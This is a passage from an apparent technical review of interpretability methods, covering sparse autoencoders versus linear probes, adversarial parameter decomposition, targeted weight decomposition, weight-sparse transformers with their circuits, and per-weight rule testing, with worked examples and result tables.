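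Other tests do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games, where the position on the board is known at every move. Their best autoencoders scored 0.85 on a board-reconstruction test, against 0.01 for autoencoders on an untrained network. In another test, Makelov and colleagues used latents to control how GPT-2 identifies the indirect object of a sentence, and an autoencoder with a frozen random decoder did much worse than trained ones. So autoencoders can find information that a network has learned, and a test with a known answer can confirm it. Such tests exist for chess and a few simple language tasks, but for few of the concepts that someone inspecting a large language model would care about.

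### The case against the method, and the replies

Critics also ask whether the decomposition is useful. A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can use a simpler tool, the linear probe, which is a linear or logistic regression trained on labelled examples to predict the concept from the activations. In the chess experiment, probes scored 0.98 and autoencoders scored 0.85. Kantamneni and colleagues tested conditions in which autoencoders might be expected to help, such as scarce data, mislabelled examples and a shift between training and test data. According to Shi and colleagues, probes built on latents did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression in every condition. Wu and colleagues also found autoencoders uncompetitive at detecting concepts and at steering a model's output, where the alternatives included prompting the model.

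Defenders of autoencoders can fairly reply that these comparisons test the wrong thing. A probe finds only concepts that somebody has thought to label, whereas an autoencoder needs no labels and might reveal something nobody was looking for, as the plots of the pneumonia model revealed its asthma term. But defenders must then justify autoencoders by the discoveries they lead to, and each discovery needs a separate check because a readable description proves so little.

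Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain why such checks are difficult in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They argue that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's internal mechanisms, has often moved too quickly from seeing a feature to explaining a computation. Information can be present in the activations without the network using it. Ablation can show that a part matters, but different accounts of what the part does may predict the same result. Other parts of the network sometimes compensate for the loss, so the measured effect also reflects their response. Hu and colleagues want researchers to state what operation a part is supposed to perform and then test what would follow elsewhere in the network.

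A July 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues gives the defenders some new evidence. They started from the words a model can produce instead of training an autoencoder. For each word and layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the chance of producing that word now or later, and averaged this over many texts to get one direction per word. They then split the activation pattern for a concept into a combination of a few of these directions and a remainder.

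Shi and colleagues report that the combination, which used at most 16 directions, typically captured only 6 to 7% of the variation in a concept's pattern. Yet when they replaced this component with another concept's, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder, which made up most of the pattern, had the same result in 5%.

This weakens the argument from reconstruction error. Much of what a dictionary fails to reproduce may have little effect on the output, and a small readable part may account for much of the behaviour. But the result can also count against autoencoders, because a dictionary trained to reproduce as much variation as possible could capture more than 90% of such a pattern and still miss the part that matters. Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether autoencoders recover that part. Their method relies on a linear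 approximation, and they used proprietary models. Shi and colleagues found no independent replication.

Even with better dictionaries, the objection would remain that they decompose activations rather than parameters. Lipton's definition of decomposability requires an explanation of every parameter, whereas Elhage and colleagues apply the term only to activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that autoencoders and transcoders have a different mathematical form from the network, which makes it hard to relate their parts to the network's weights. Someone who finds a faulty latent may therefore not know which weights to change. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize the gap between a learned replacement and the original model. Both groups propose decomposing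 the weights directly, while others train networks to have few connections from the start.

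## Decomposing a deep network's weights

A network's activations change with every input, but its weights, which determine what it computes, stay the same once training ends. Researchers who decompose the weights hope to find parts whose description holds for every input. A description based on transcoders may not, because transcoders can compute things that the layers they imitate can't. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to predict how the original network will behave on unfamiliar kinds of text. If the parts are instead pieces of the weights, any selection of them is a set of weights that the original network could have had.

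### From whole-network components to rank-one pieces

A network's weights can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, and parameter decomposition looks for one in which only a few terms are needed for each input. Braun and colleagues proposed the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. Christensen and Smith (2025) explain in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* that this method trained a set of components to add up to the network's weights and used only the components that contributed most to the output on each example. Every component contained a number for each weight, so 100 components took 100 times as much memory as the network.

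Stochastic parameter decomposition, which followed later that year, uses much smaller pieces. Each piece belongs to a single weight matrix and has rank one, so two lists of numbers determine all its entries. A second network learns to estimate which pieces are necessary for processing an input, and training checks the estimates by weakening the other pieces at random.

Researchers had tried both methods mainly on toy models. Christensen and Smith extended the second one to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and started with a task whose solution they knew. A marker appears twice in a sequence of random tokens, the second time at the end, and the network has to output the token that followed the first marker. A small two-layer network solves this in two steps. It records at each token which token came before it, then looks for the token that came after a marker.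 The decomposition recovered both steps. It needed one piece in each of five matrices and eleven in the sixth, which has to carry the identity of the token the network found, out of 128 tokens.

### A two-by-two example

A rank-one piece reads one weighted sum of its inputs and writes a multiple of one fixed pattern to its outputs. Here is a matrix split into two such pieces:

```
    W             A             B
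|  5   1 |  =  |  3   3 |  +  |  2  −2 |
|  1   5 |     |  3   3 |     | −2   2 |
```

For inputs x and y, piece A computes x + y and adds three times the sum to each output. Piece B computes x − y, adds twice the difference to the first output, and subtracts twice the difference from the second. For the input (1, 1), W gives (6, 6), all from A, because x − y is 0. For (1, −1), W gives (4, −4), all from B.

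Splitting W into its two columns would also give two rank-one pieces, but then both of these inputs would need both pieces. If inputs like (1, 0) and (0, 1) were the common ones, splitting by columns would be better. The weights alone therefore don't determine the best split, so the method needs data. It also allows more pieces than a matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate learned features in superposition.

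### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

Bushnaq and colleagues' method of April 2026, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), trains the pieces as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces and a remainder, which contains whatever the pieces leave out.
2. Run the original network on some text and feed its activations to a second network. For each piece and each token, the second network estimates an importance g between 0 and 1. The remainder always has importance 0.
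3. Multiply each piece by m = g + (1 − g)·r, where r is any number from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 stays whole whatever r is. A piece with importance 0 may stay, shrink or disappear.
4. Run the network with the altered weights, once with random values of r and once with values that a search has chosen to make the output as wrong as possible. Measure the KL divergence from the original output each time.
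5. Adjust the pieces and the second network by gradient descent to lower both divergences, the total importance and the size of the remainder.

The search in step 4 is the "adversarial" part and the main change from the stochastic method. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without it, they could find values of r that made the network perform worse than random guessing, even though randomly chosen values did little harm.

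A further penalty discourages pieces that do two unrelated jobs. For each piece, the penalty is n × log2(1 + n), where n is the number of tokens on which the piece matters. A piece that matters on 1,023 tokens has a penalty of 10,230, while two pieces that matter on 511 tokens each have a combined penalty of 9,198, so separating the jobs lowers the total penalty during training.

The second network's published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as in the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues used it to decompose. Nobody has explained how it reaches its estimates, but the search in step 4 tests them directly, so a user doesn't have to take them on trust.

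### Why the pieces must be removable in any combination

It might seem enough to remove all the unimportant pieces at once and check that the output stays the same. The matrix W shows why it isn't. Suppose someone keeps A, which gives the right output for (1, 1), and makes up a piece D that gives the right output for (1, 0). A remainder R makes the sum come out right:

```
    W             A             D             R
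|  5   1 |  =  |  3   3 |  +  |  5   0 |  +  | −3  −2 |
|  1   5 |     |  3   3 |     |  1   0 |     | −3   2 |
```

This split looks simpler than the first one. It needs only D for the input (1, 0), whereas the first split needs both A and B. Now take the input (1, 1), for which only A is supposed to matter:

| Left in place | Output for (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| A | 6, 6 |
| A, D and R | 6, 6 |
| A and D | 11, 7 |
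| A and R | 1, 5 |

On this input, D writes +5 to the first output and R writes −5, so both are active but cancel each other. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the output by 5. In the first split, B reads 0 on this input, so shrinking or removing it changes nothing.

A method that only removed all the unimportant pieces at once could take this trick further by inventing one piece for each training text. It could then reproduce every output exactly, but the pieces would form a lookup table that has nothing to do with how the network works. The stricter rule excludes such tables. It also lets researchers combine explanations, because if one set of pieces accounts for one text and a second set for another, the two sets together should still give the right output for both.

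### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and decomposed its 24 weight matrices. They left out the table that converts tokens to activations and back, which contains more than half of the parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces they allowed for, 9,972 were live at the end of training, meaning their average importance exceeded one millionth. On average, 205 pieces, or 2.1% of the live ones, had any importance at a given token.

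The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different selections of pieces, always without the remainder. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

| Pieces used | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
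| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss of 2.72 confirms that the pieces add up to almost exactly the original weights. This says little about faithfulness, since splitting every matrix into its columns would score a perfect 2.71. (The drop to 82.4% looks large only because a model's loss falls very slowly late in training.)

The last two rows test whether the important pieces are sufficient. With only those pieces, the typical probability of the right token is 21% to 27% lower than in the original model, so the selection misses something important. Measured in compute, the loss is similar to that from the GPT-4 autoencoder, which recovered about 10%. However, the autoencoder replaced activations at only one depth, while this test replaces all 24 matrices at once, and the models are too different for a close comparison. Bushnaq and colleagues say they could easily have made these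 two results almost perfect by training for them, but chose not to because a lookup table would also do well on them.

The worst-case search tests the stricter rule. It can weaken or remove only the parts that the second network rated unimportant, and it must use the same choice for 128 different texts.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
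| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A model that ignored the text and guessed evenly among all 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8. By 160 steps, the altered model is far worse than that because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens. So for this decomposition, the claim that "these pieces don't matter here" does not hold for every possible combination.

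Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness, but they argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. In a network with superposition, many idle pieces each add a little noise. If 50 of them add +0.1 and 50 add −0.1, the noise cancels, but a search that removes only the negative ones shifts the output by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a decomposition is good enough if it withstands the removals people would realistically make. This standard is sensible for a researcher who wants to edit a model and can check the result, but less reassuring for an inspector who wants to conclude that some part of a model plays no role in a decision.

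### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model, then used VPD and the transcoders separately to replace the neurons in all four layers. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did, whichever way the researchers counted the parts. But VPD had an advantage in this comparison because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on the output of each layer.

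Training the transcoders on the final output too eliminated VPD's lead. The best transcoders with 16 active latents per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with roughly 0.42 for VPD. However, these transcoders had always received the original model's activations as input. When each one instead received what the earlier transcoders had produced, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on that second kind of input did badly when given the original model's activations. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 with both kinds of input, and also when only one layer was replaced at a time.

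Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of reproducing what each layer does. That seems right, since a faithful copy of a layer should work wherever the layer does. The matched test therefore supports VPD's faithfulness, but it undercuts the claim that VPD predicts text better for the same number of parts.

VPD also seems less prone to splitting one feature into several. When Bushnaq and colleagues raised the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the transcoders used nearly all the latents they were given. In a second test, 57% of the latents in the smaller of two transcoder dictionaries had more than one close match in the larger one, compared with 2.7% for VPD's pieces. This test is less convincing because VPD's pieces often have no close match in another run.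 Across random seeds, the average similarity between what a piece writes and what its best match writes was 0.48, where 1 means identical and untrained pieces score 0.13. Transcoders for single layers scored 0.81 with their usual training and 0.44 when trained on the final output.

So the results of decomposing the weights still depend on the random seed, as they do with autoencoders. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

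### What the pieces do

Many of the pieces are readable. For example, one matters on conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another on the word "it". To compare methods, Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several texts on which a piece matters and one on which it doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD's pieces did about as well as the latents of ordinary transcoders, as long as importances below 0.1 were ignored.

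The method also works on attention, which researchers have found hard to decompose with transcoders. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and researchers have usually studied one head at a time. In the second layer of this model, the pieces that determine where the model attends all have weights in more than one head. One pair, active on nearly every token, directs attention to recent tokens in several heads, so examining a single head would reveal only part of that mechanism.

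To see how pieces work together, Bushnaq and colleagues gave the model the words "The princess lost", after which it predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. They recalculated the importances for this prediction, using the worst-case search, and 150 pieces remained. Of the two strongest routes through these pieces, one uses the attention in the last layer to carry the information that the princess is female to the position of "lost". The other detects that "lost" is a verb and makes a pronoun more likely. Ablating the piece at the end of the first route changes the model's top prediction to "his".

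They then repeated the procedure without the search, and only six pieces remained, almost exactly the main ones on those two routes. With these six alone, the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.895, higher than in the original model. The six pieces also work for "The lady lost". But they are an incomplete explanation, because they can produce the answer but can't suppress the routes that lead to other answers. When the search could choose which of the other pieces to leave in, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the 150 pieces under the same kind of search.

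Bushnaq and colleagues believe that a large share of published circuits have this flaw, because researchers found them by removing parts without a worst-case test. In their own case study, a person can understand the six-piece account, but it is unfaithful, and nobody has fully explained the 150-piece account. Even a full explanation of how strongly each piece influences the next would not be enough to calculate the model's output, since it would leave out how the pieces combine inside the neurons.

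### Editing the model by hand

If we know what a piece does, changing it should change the model's behaviour predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece in the third layer that matters on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly ever on colons elsewhere. They left what the piece reads unchanged and replaced what it writes with the direction that makes the letter "o" more likely. The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

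For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, which are small corrections to the same weight matrix, to have the same effect as the hand edit. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the neighbouring text less than the hand edit did, but other text more. One trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. They say they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons.

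The edit shows that the researchers had understood the piece, but it is not yet a better way to change a model. The adapters still depended on the decomposition for their training examples, which were the places where the emoticon piece mattered. Finding where a behaviour occurs may prove as useful as editing the piece.

### Decomposing only what a task uses

A full decomposition takes a lot of computation, and many questions concern only one kind of behaviour. Christensen and Smith had already decomposed GPT-2 small, an older language model from OpenAI, on just two sentences, which said that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active pieces. Suppressing one or two of them in the original model made it much less likely to predict the right sport for one athlete, with little effect on its prediction for the other.

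So little text exercises only a few directions in the activations. What a piece does in all the other directions is arbitrary, so removing it can have unpredictable effects on other text. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, workshop paper, July 2026) solves this by training on ordinary text as well. On the chosen text, the search may remove the remainder, so the pieces have to produce the network's output without it. On ordinary text, the remainder always stays in place. Training penalizes a piece's importance on both kinds of text but doesn't penalize the remainder, so it moves anything not needed for the chosen text into the remainder.

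In one experiment, the researchers decomposed the four-layer model using only text in CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces. A model made of only these pieces has a divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried. However, they could not remove the model's knowledge of CSS by deleting all 1,638 pieces, because the model also uses many of them for other text. Deleting individual pieces specific to CSS worsened the model's CSS predictions and left its predictions for other languages unchanged.

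Their most persuasive experiment used a 12-layer model that completes the Python code "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". The decomposition found 248 pieces for these two prompts. Deleting the pieces specific to these prompts erased both completions, while the divergence on almost all other text was less than 0.01. When Vigouroux and Sharkey left ordinary text out of the training, deleting pieces did heavy damage on other text, which suggests caution about the GPT-2 experiment.

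They then swapped what the numpy piece and the pandas piece write, in each of two pairs. The edited models completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". They tried only these two pairs, and the pieces had not been trained to be swapped. A successful swap is better evidence of understanding than a deletion, because many kinds of damage can destroy a completion but few would replace it with the other library's.

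Short memorised phrases are an easy target, as Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge. They also warn that a network may have two mechanisms for the same task. The decomposition could then reproduce the behaviour with one and leave the other in the remainder. Anyone who wanted to remove a dangerous ability from a model would need to rule that out.

### The distance to frontier models

The 12-layer model is about the size of GPT-2 small. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that decomposing a frontier model would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude, with no known answer to guide the engineering. Decomposing even a small model already takes a lot of computation. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per weight for each token), training VPD's second network alone took about twice as much computation as training the language model it was meant to explain.

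Tests by rival groups suggest that computation is not the only obstacle. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one weight matrix of Gemma 2 2B. A language model asked to pick the odd one out of five examples was right 20% of the time for VPD, no better than chance, and 62% of the time for their own method. They blame VPD's reliance on the final output, because the training signal has to travel back through many layers. Their method instead compares each matrix's output with the original's, and VPD improved when they added this comparison to its training. In Yan and colleagues' tests on single matrices, VPD in its original form did not stay close enough to the model's loss for them to compare circuits. Both groups were promoting alternatives, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that VPD needs extensive tuning for each new model, so these results may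 understate what it can do.

The alternatives scale to larger models by dropping some of VPD's requirements. Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen 3 8B, tying each piece of the weights to a learned feature in the activations. They did not require the pieces to add up to the original weights or to be removable in any combination, because adding those requirements had mixed or negative effects. By their definition, a transcoder is also a parameter decomposition, which blurs the distinction that motivated the approach.

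Yan and colleagues approximate each weight matrix by the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros, so every piece reads from and writes to only a few places. The method needs no second network and uses less than 1% of the data that the trained alternatives used. They tested it on single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters. When they replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices of GPT-2 small at once, the small errors could add up, so they retrained the remaining nonzero values to predict text. Nothing in that retraining keeps the product of the two matrices close to the original weights, so an explanation of the retrained pieces may not apply to the original model.

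## Networks trained to have few connections

Yan and colleagues set weights to zero in a finished network, but a network can also be trained from the start to have mostly zero weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI in which as few as 1 in 1,000 weights are nonzero. They expected this to make superposition harder, because a neuron that reads from and writes to only a few places can't easily spread a concept over many of them. Neural additive models also restrict connections, but they keep the input variables separate, whereas a weight-sparse network can still combine any of its inputs. Unlike a transcoder, the sparse network is itself the model being studied, so researchers don't have to check how well it imitates another one.

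### Training with mostly zeros

The models are transformers that write Python code. Most have eight layers and read up to 256 tokens at a time. Their training adds one operation to the usual procedure:

1. Start with a network whose weights are all free to be nonzero.
2. Take an ordinary training step on every weight, including those currently at zero.
3. In each weight matrix, keep the weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
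4. Repeat, and lower the share of weights kept over the first half of training until it reaches the target.

A weight that step 3 has set to zero can become nonzero again. For example, if the next training step moves it to 0.03 and a surviving weight has shrunk to 0.02, step 3 keeps the first and sets the second to zero. The procedure leaves each neuron at least four nonzero weights, because neurons with fewer tend to stop doing anything. It also keeps only the largest activations, usually a quarter of them, at each point where a layer reads, computes or writes.

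The models keep one dense part, a table that has a score for every pair of tokens and adds to the prediction based on the latest token alone. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each is easy to interpret because it is the score one token gives another as its successor. Without the table, the few nonzero weights would have to store these pairs.

### Finding a circuit by pruning

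Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A node in a circuit is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one channel (one number) of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. So a neuron that reads one channel and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

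To find the circuit, they kept the model's weights fixed and gave every node a switch, which is on when its learned number is positive. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to lower the task loss plus a penalty for every node that is on. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a sigmoid instead. A node that is off is held at its average activation over the training data. The target task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

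The researchers then tested each circuit with two ablations. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average to see whether the circuit was sufficient, and fixed the circuit while leaving the rest intact to see whether it was necessary. The circuits passed both tests, keeping the task loss at its target on their own, while the model did badly without them. But before the first test, the researchers rescaled the pruned model's output scores to fit the task, and they say it is unclear whether this is principled.

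Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. This held at every level of task performance tested.

### A circuit that closes strings

In one task, the model has to close a string in code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

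First, two neurons in the earliest layer respond to the token that opens the string. One produces a "quote detector", which is positive for both single and double quotation marks. The other produces a "quote type classifier", which is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.

The second step happens in an attention head several layers later. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token in the text so far, turns the matches into shares that add up to 1, and averages the tokens' values in those proportions. Here the query is a positive constant, the key is the quote detector and the value is the type classifier. The head therefore attends to the opening mark, wherever it is, and copies its type to the end of the text.

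As an example with invented numbers, suppose the query is 1, the opening mark has a key of 5, and four other tokens have keys of 0. The opening mark then gets e^5/(e^5 + 4), or 97%, of the attention. If the opening mark's value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens' values are 0, the head writes 0.97 or −0.97, and the sign determines which mark the model prints.

The node that carries this result has the same meaning in ordinary code, where it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose it as a clear example and say that other nodes in the circuit are less clear. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. With so few edges, someone might trace the circuit from the weights alone, without first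 knowing what task to look for.

### A circuit that counts brackets, badly

A second circuit decides whether to close a Python list with `]` or `]]`, depending on whether the list lies inside another list. In simplified form it has 7 nodes and 4 edges:

1. The token for an opening bracket activates a "bracket detector".
2. An attention head gives nearly equal shares to all the tokens so far, so it writes the detector's average over the whole text. The circuit uses this average as the depth of nesting.
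3. A second head compares the average with a threshold, and favours `]]` only if the average is high enough.

This kind of average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. The table uses invented numbers, with a detector value of 1 for each opening bracket and a threshold of 0.15.

| Code | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
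| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]` |

Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the circuit and then found them in the full, unpruned model. As nested lists grew longer, the model's mistakes followed the declining activation of the channel that holds the average. These successful predictions are much better evidence than a low task loss, because the pruning had not selected the circuit for its behaviour on such lists. The test resembles the trap apartments in the house-price experiments, which the researchers also designed by reading a model's parts.

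Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use the same averaging, but they could fail for a different reason.

Explaining this circuit took more manual work than explaining the first. The researchers removed some redundant parts and rescaled two activations to compensate, a step they warn can hide superposition if used carelessly. The circuit's 6 channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the explanation add 1,217 more. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without data from the task.

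Gao and colleagues analysed three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and had picked them because they looked simple. The third tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. They are confident about the string circuit and reasonably confident about the bracket circuit, but say only that they believe their account of the third.

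### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

Pruning searches an enormous number of possible circuits for a small one that gives the right answers, so it may find one that the model never used. Drori (2026) repeated the experiment in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, using sparse models trained on simple stories. On two of the three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark, only two of the sparse models did.

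Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. In the ordinary version, the model reads the beginning of a sentence about a named person and has to continue with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No model had learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. This circuit was harder to find than the one for the ordinary task, which needed about 10 nodes, but it was still small.

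Another task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned only on sentences with one man and one woman, where a circuit could also succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second person. The full model didn't use that shortcut, since it was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs that differed only in their random seed, 77 reached the target loss. Many of these found a circuit that was almost always wrong when the genders matched.

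Some nodes also changed their role. One detected questions in the pruned model but not in the original. In another circuit, a head that had attended to the person's name now attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the remaining values were close to zero everywhere except at names. Normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, causes part of the problem. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so normalisation magnifies the few that remain. When Drori kept the scale of the original model, the circuits became much larger.

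Drori mostly fixed pruned nodes at zero instead of at their average, because this gave smaller circuits. Using averages might have made the circuits more faithful, but the one for choosing between "he" and "she" would have needed about 100 nodes. So Drori's results don't refute the string circuit, which Gao and colleagues also checked by changing activations by hand. The results do show that a small circuit with a low loss can be the wrong explanation, as Bushnaq and colleagues found with their six-piece account of "her". Drori also stresses that the results are evidence against the pruning method and leave open whether sparse training is a good idea. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits would not fully pass a stricter test, in which a node outside the circuit may take any value it has on ordinary text.

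### The price of sparsity

If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the model worse at predicting code but makes its circuits smaller. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights predicts code better and has smaller circuits, since there are more possible positions for those weights. But Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training for longer lowered the loss on ordinary code but generally made the circuits larger.

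Circuit size is also only one measure of readability. A part is easier to describe if it is either on or off, so Gao and colleagues tried restricting each node in a circuit to two values. Under this restriction, the results were noisy but tended to get worse as the weights became sparser. Two values may not be enough for some nodes. The node that holds the depth of nesting, for example, needs separate values for code outside a list, a flat list and a nested list.

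Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Current chips do most of their arithmetic in circuits built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. They are inefficient when nonzero weights are scattered among zeros. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to bring each weight to the right place, so Gao and colleagues expect that these models will never be as efficient as dense ones. In the forum post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes of a "terrible cost" and says he accepts the drawback of having to train a new model because the circuits are so clean.

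Yan and colleagues compared this approach with their own, which splits the matrices of an existing model into sparse factors. They trained a sparse model the size of GPT-2 small on 2.88 billion tokens. Factoring GPT-2 itself gave nearly the same loss (3.44 against 3.45) with the same number of nonzero weights and used only 20.6 million tokens, not counting the text OpenAI had already used to train GPT-2. On two of four tasks, ablating the circuits found in the sparse-trained model hardly harmed its performance, so those circuits were not necessary. However, about a third of that model's weights were nonzero, and nothing limited its activations. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about models with only 1 nonzero weight in 1,000.

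### Bridges to ordinary models

Nobody will build a frontier model this way, so sparse training is most useful if it can also explain dense models. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. There is one bridge before each attention layer and each layer of neurons. Its encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and its decoder converts them back.

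Training penalises errors in the translation. It also penalises the KL divergence between the dense model's output and the output of hybrids that start in one model, cross a single bridge and finish in the other. These hybrids would perform badly if the sparse model had learned to give the same answers as the dense model but computed them differently.

They tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. In its sparse partner, they found the quote type classifier and worked out how its activation would change if a double-quoted string were single-quoted. They translated this change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, they took code ending in `return True`, which a new line should follow, and altered a channel that marks lines beginning with words such as `while`.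 This made the dense model more likely to print a colon, as it would after `while True`, but the effect was weaker.

The tests show that a direction found in the sparse model has the expected effect in the dense one, but not that the dense model computes its answer with the same circuit. A linear probe might have found a direction that works as well. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest using bridges on a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusals, because a sparse copy of everything a frontier model does would take too much compute.

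### Testing one weight at a time

A circuit explains a few dozen nodes on one task, while Lipton asked for an explanation of every parameter. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, put this question to single weights across ordinary text. For each weight they tested, they looked for a short rule that says when the weight matters:

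1. Set the weight to zero everywhere and measure how much the model's loss rises.
2. Show a language model the places where the predictions changed most, and have it write up to 100 candidate rules. Each rule is a few lines of Python that look at a token and up to eight neighbours on either side and return true or false.
3. Put the weight back only where the rule is true. The recovery is the share of the rise in loss that this undoes.
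4. Put the weight back only where the rule is false. The inverse is the share that this undoes.
5. Accept the rule if its recovery is at least 0.75, its inverse is at most 0.25, and it is true at no more than half of all positions.

In an invented example, a model's loss rises from 2.3400 to 2.3410 when a certain weight is removed. Restoring the weight only at digits lowers the loss to 2.3401, so the recovery of the rule "the token is a digit" is 0.0009/0.0010, or 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else instead lowers the loss only to 2.3409, so the inverse is 0.1. The table compares this rule with three others for the same weight.

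| Rule | True at | Recovery | Inverse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token is a digit | 5% | 0.90 | 0.10 | Accepted |
| The token is a 7 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.90 | Too narrow |
| A coin comes up heads | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Unrelated |
| The token is not a comma | 95% | 0.97 | 0.03 | Too broad |

The last rule shows the need for the limit on coverage. It recovers nearly everything only because it puts the weight back almost everywhere.

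Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested two sparse models, Gao and colleagues' Python model and one of Drori's, and two dense models, Drori's dense counterpart and Pythia-70m, a general language model with 70 million parameters. A good rule also had to work on text that the language model had not seen when it wrote the rule. By the strictest count, they could explain 15.0% of the nonzero weights in the Python model and 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in the dense models.

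Their abstracts give higher figures. The conference abstract reports 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, counting every weight whose rule passed on one sample of unseen text. The strict count also requires that, over ten separate samples, the score stay reliably above what a weight with no explanation would get. Many rules for dense models had passed by chance on the single sample, so this condition removed most of them. A later abstract reports that 12 to 31% of weights have such a description. Both ends of that range exceed the strict rates for sparse models, so the figures presumably don't reflect the added condition.

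These percentages depend on how the rules are written as well as on the network. When a different language model wrote the rules, the share of weights explained changed by up to 30 percentage points, though the ranking of the four networks stayed the same. The rules also can't express meanings, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. One weight in the string circuit had no good rule when the rules could use only the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The weight passed when the rules could also use the previous eight tokens.

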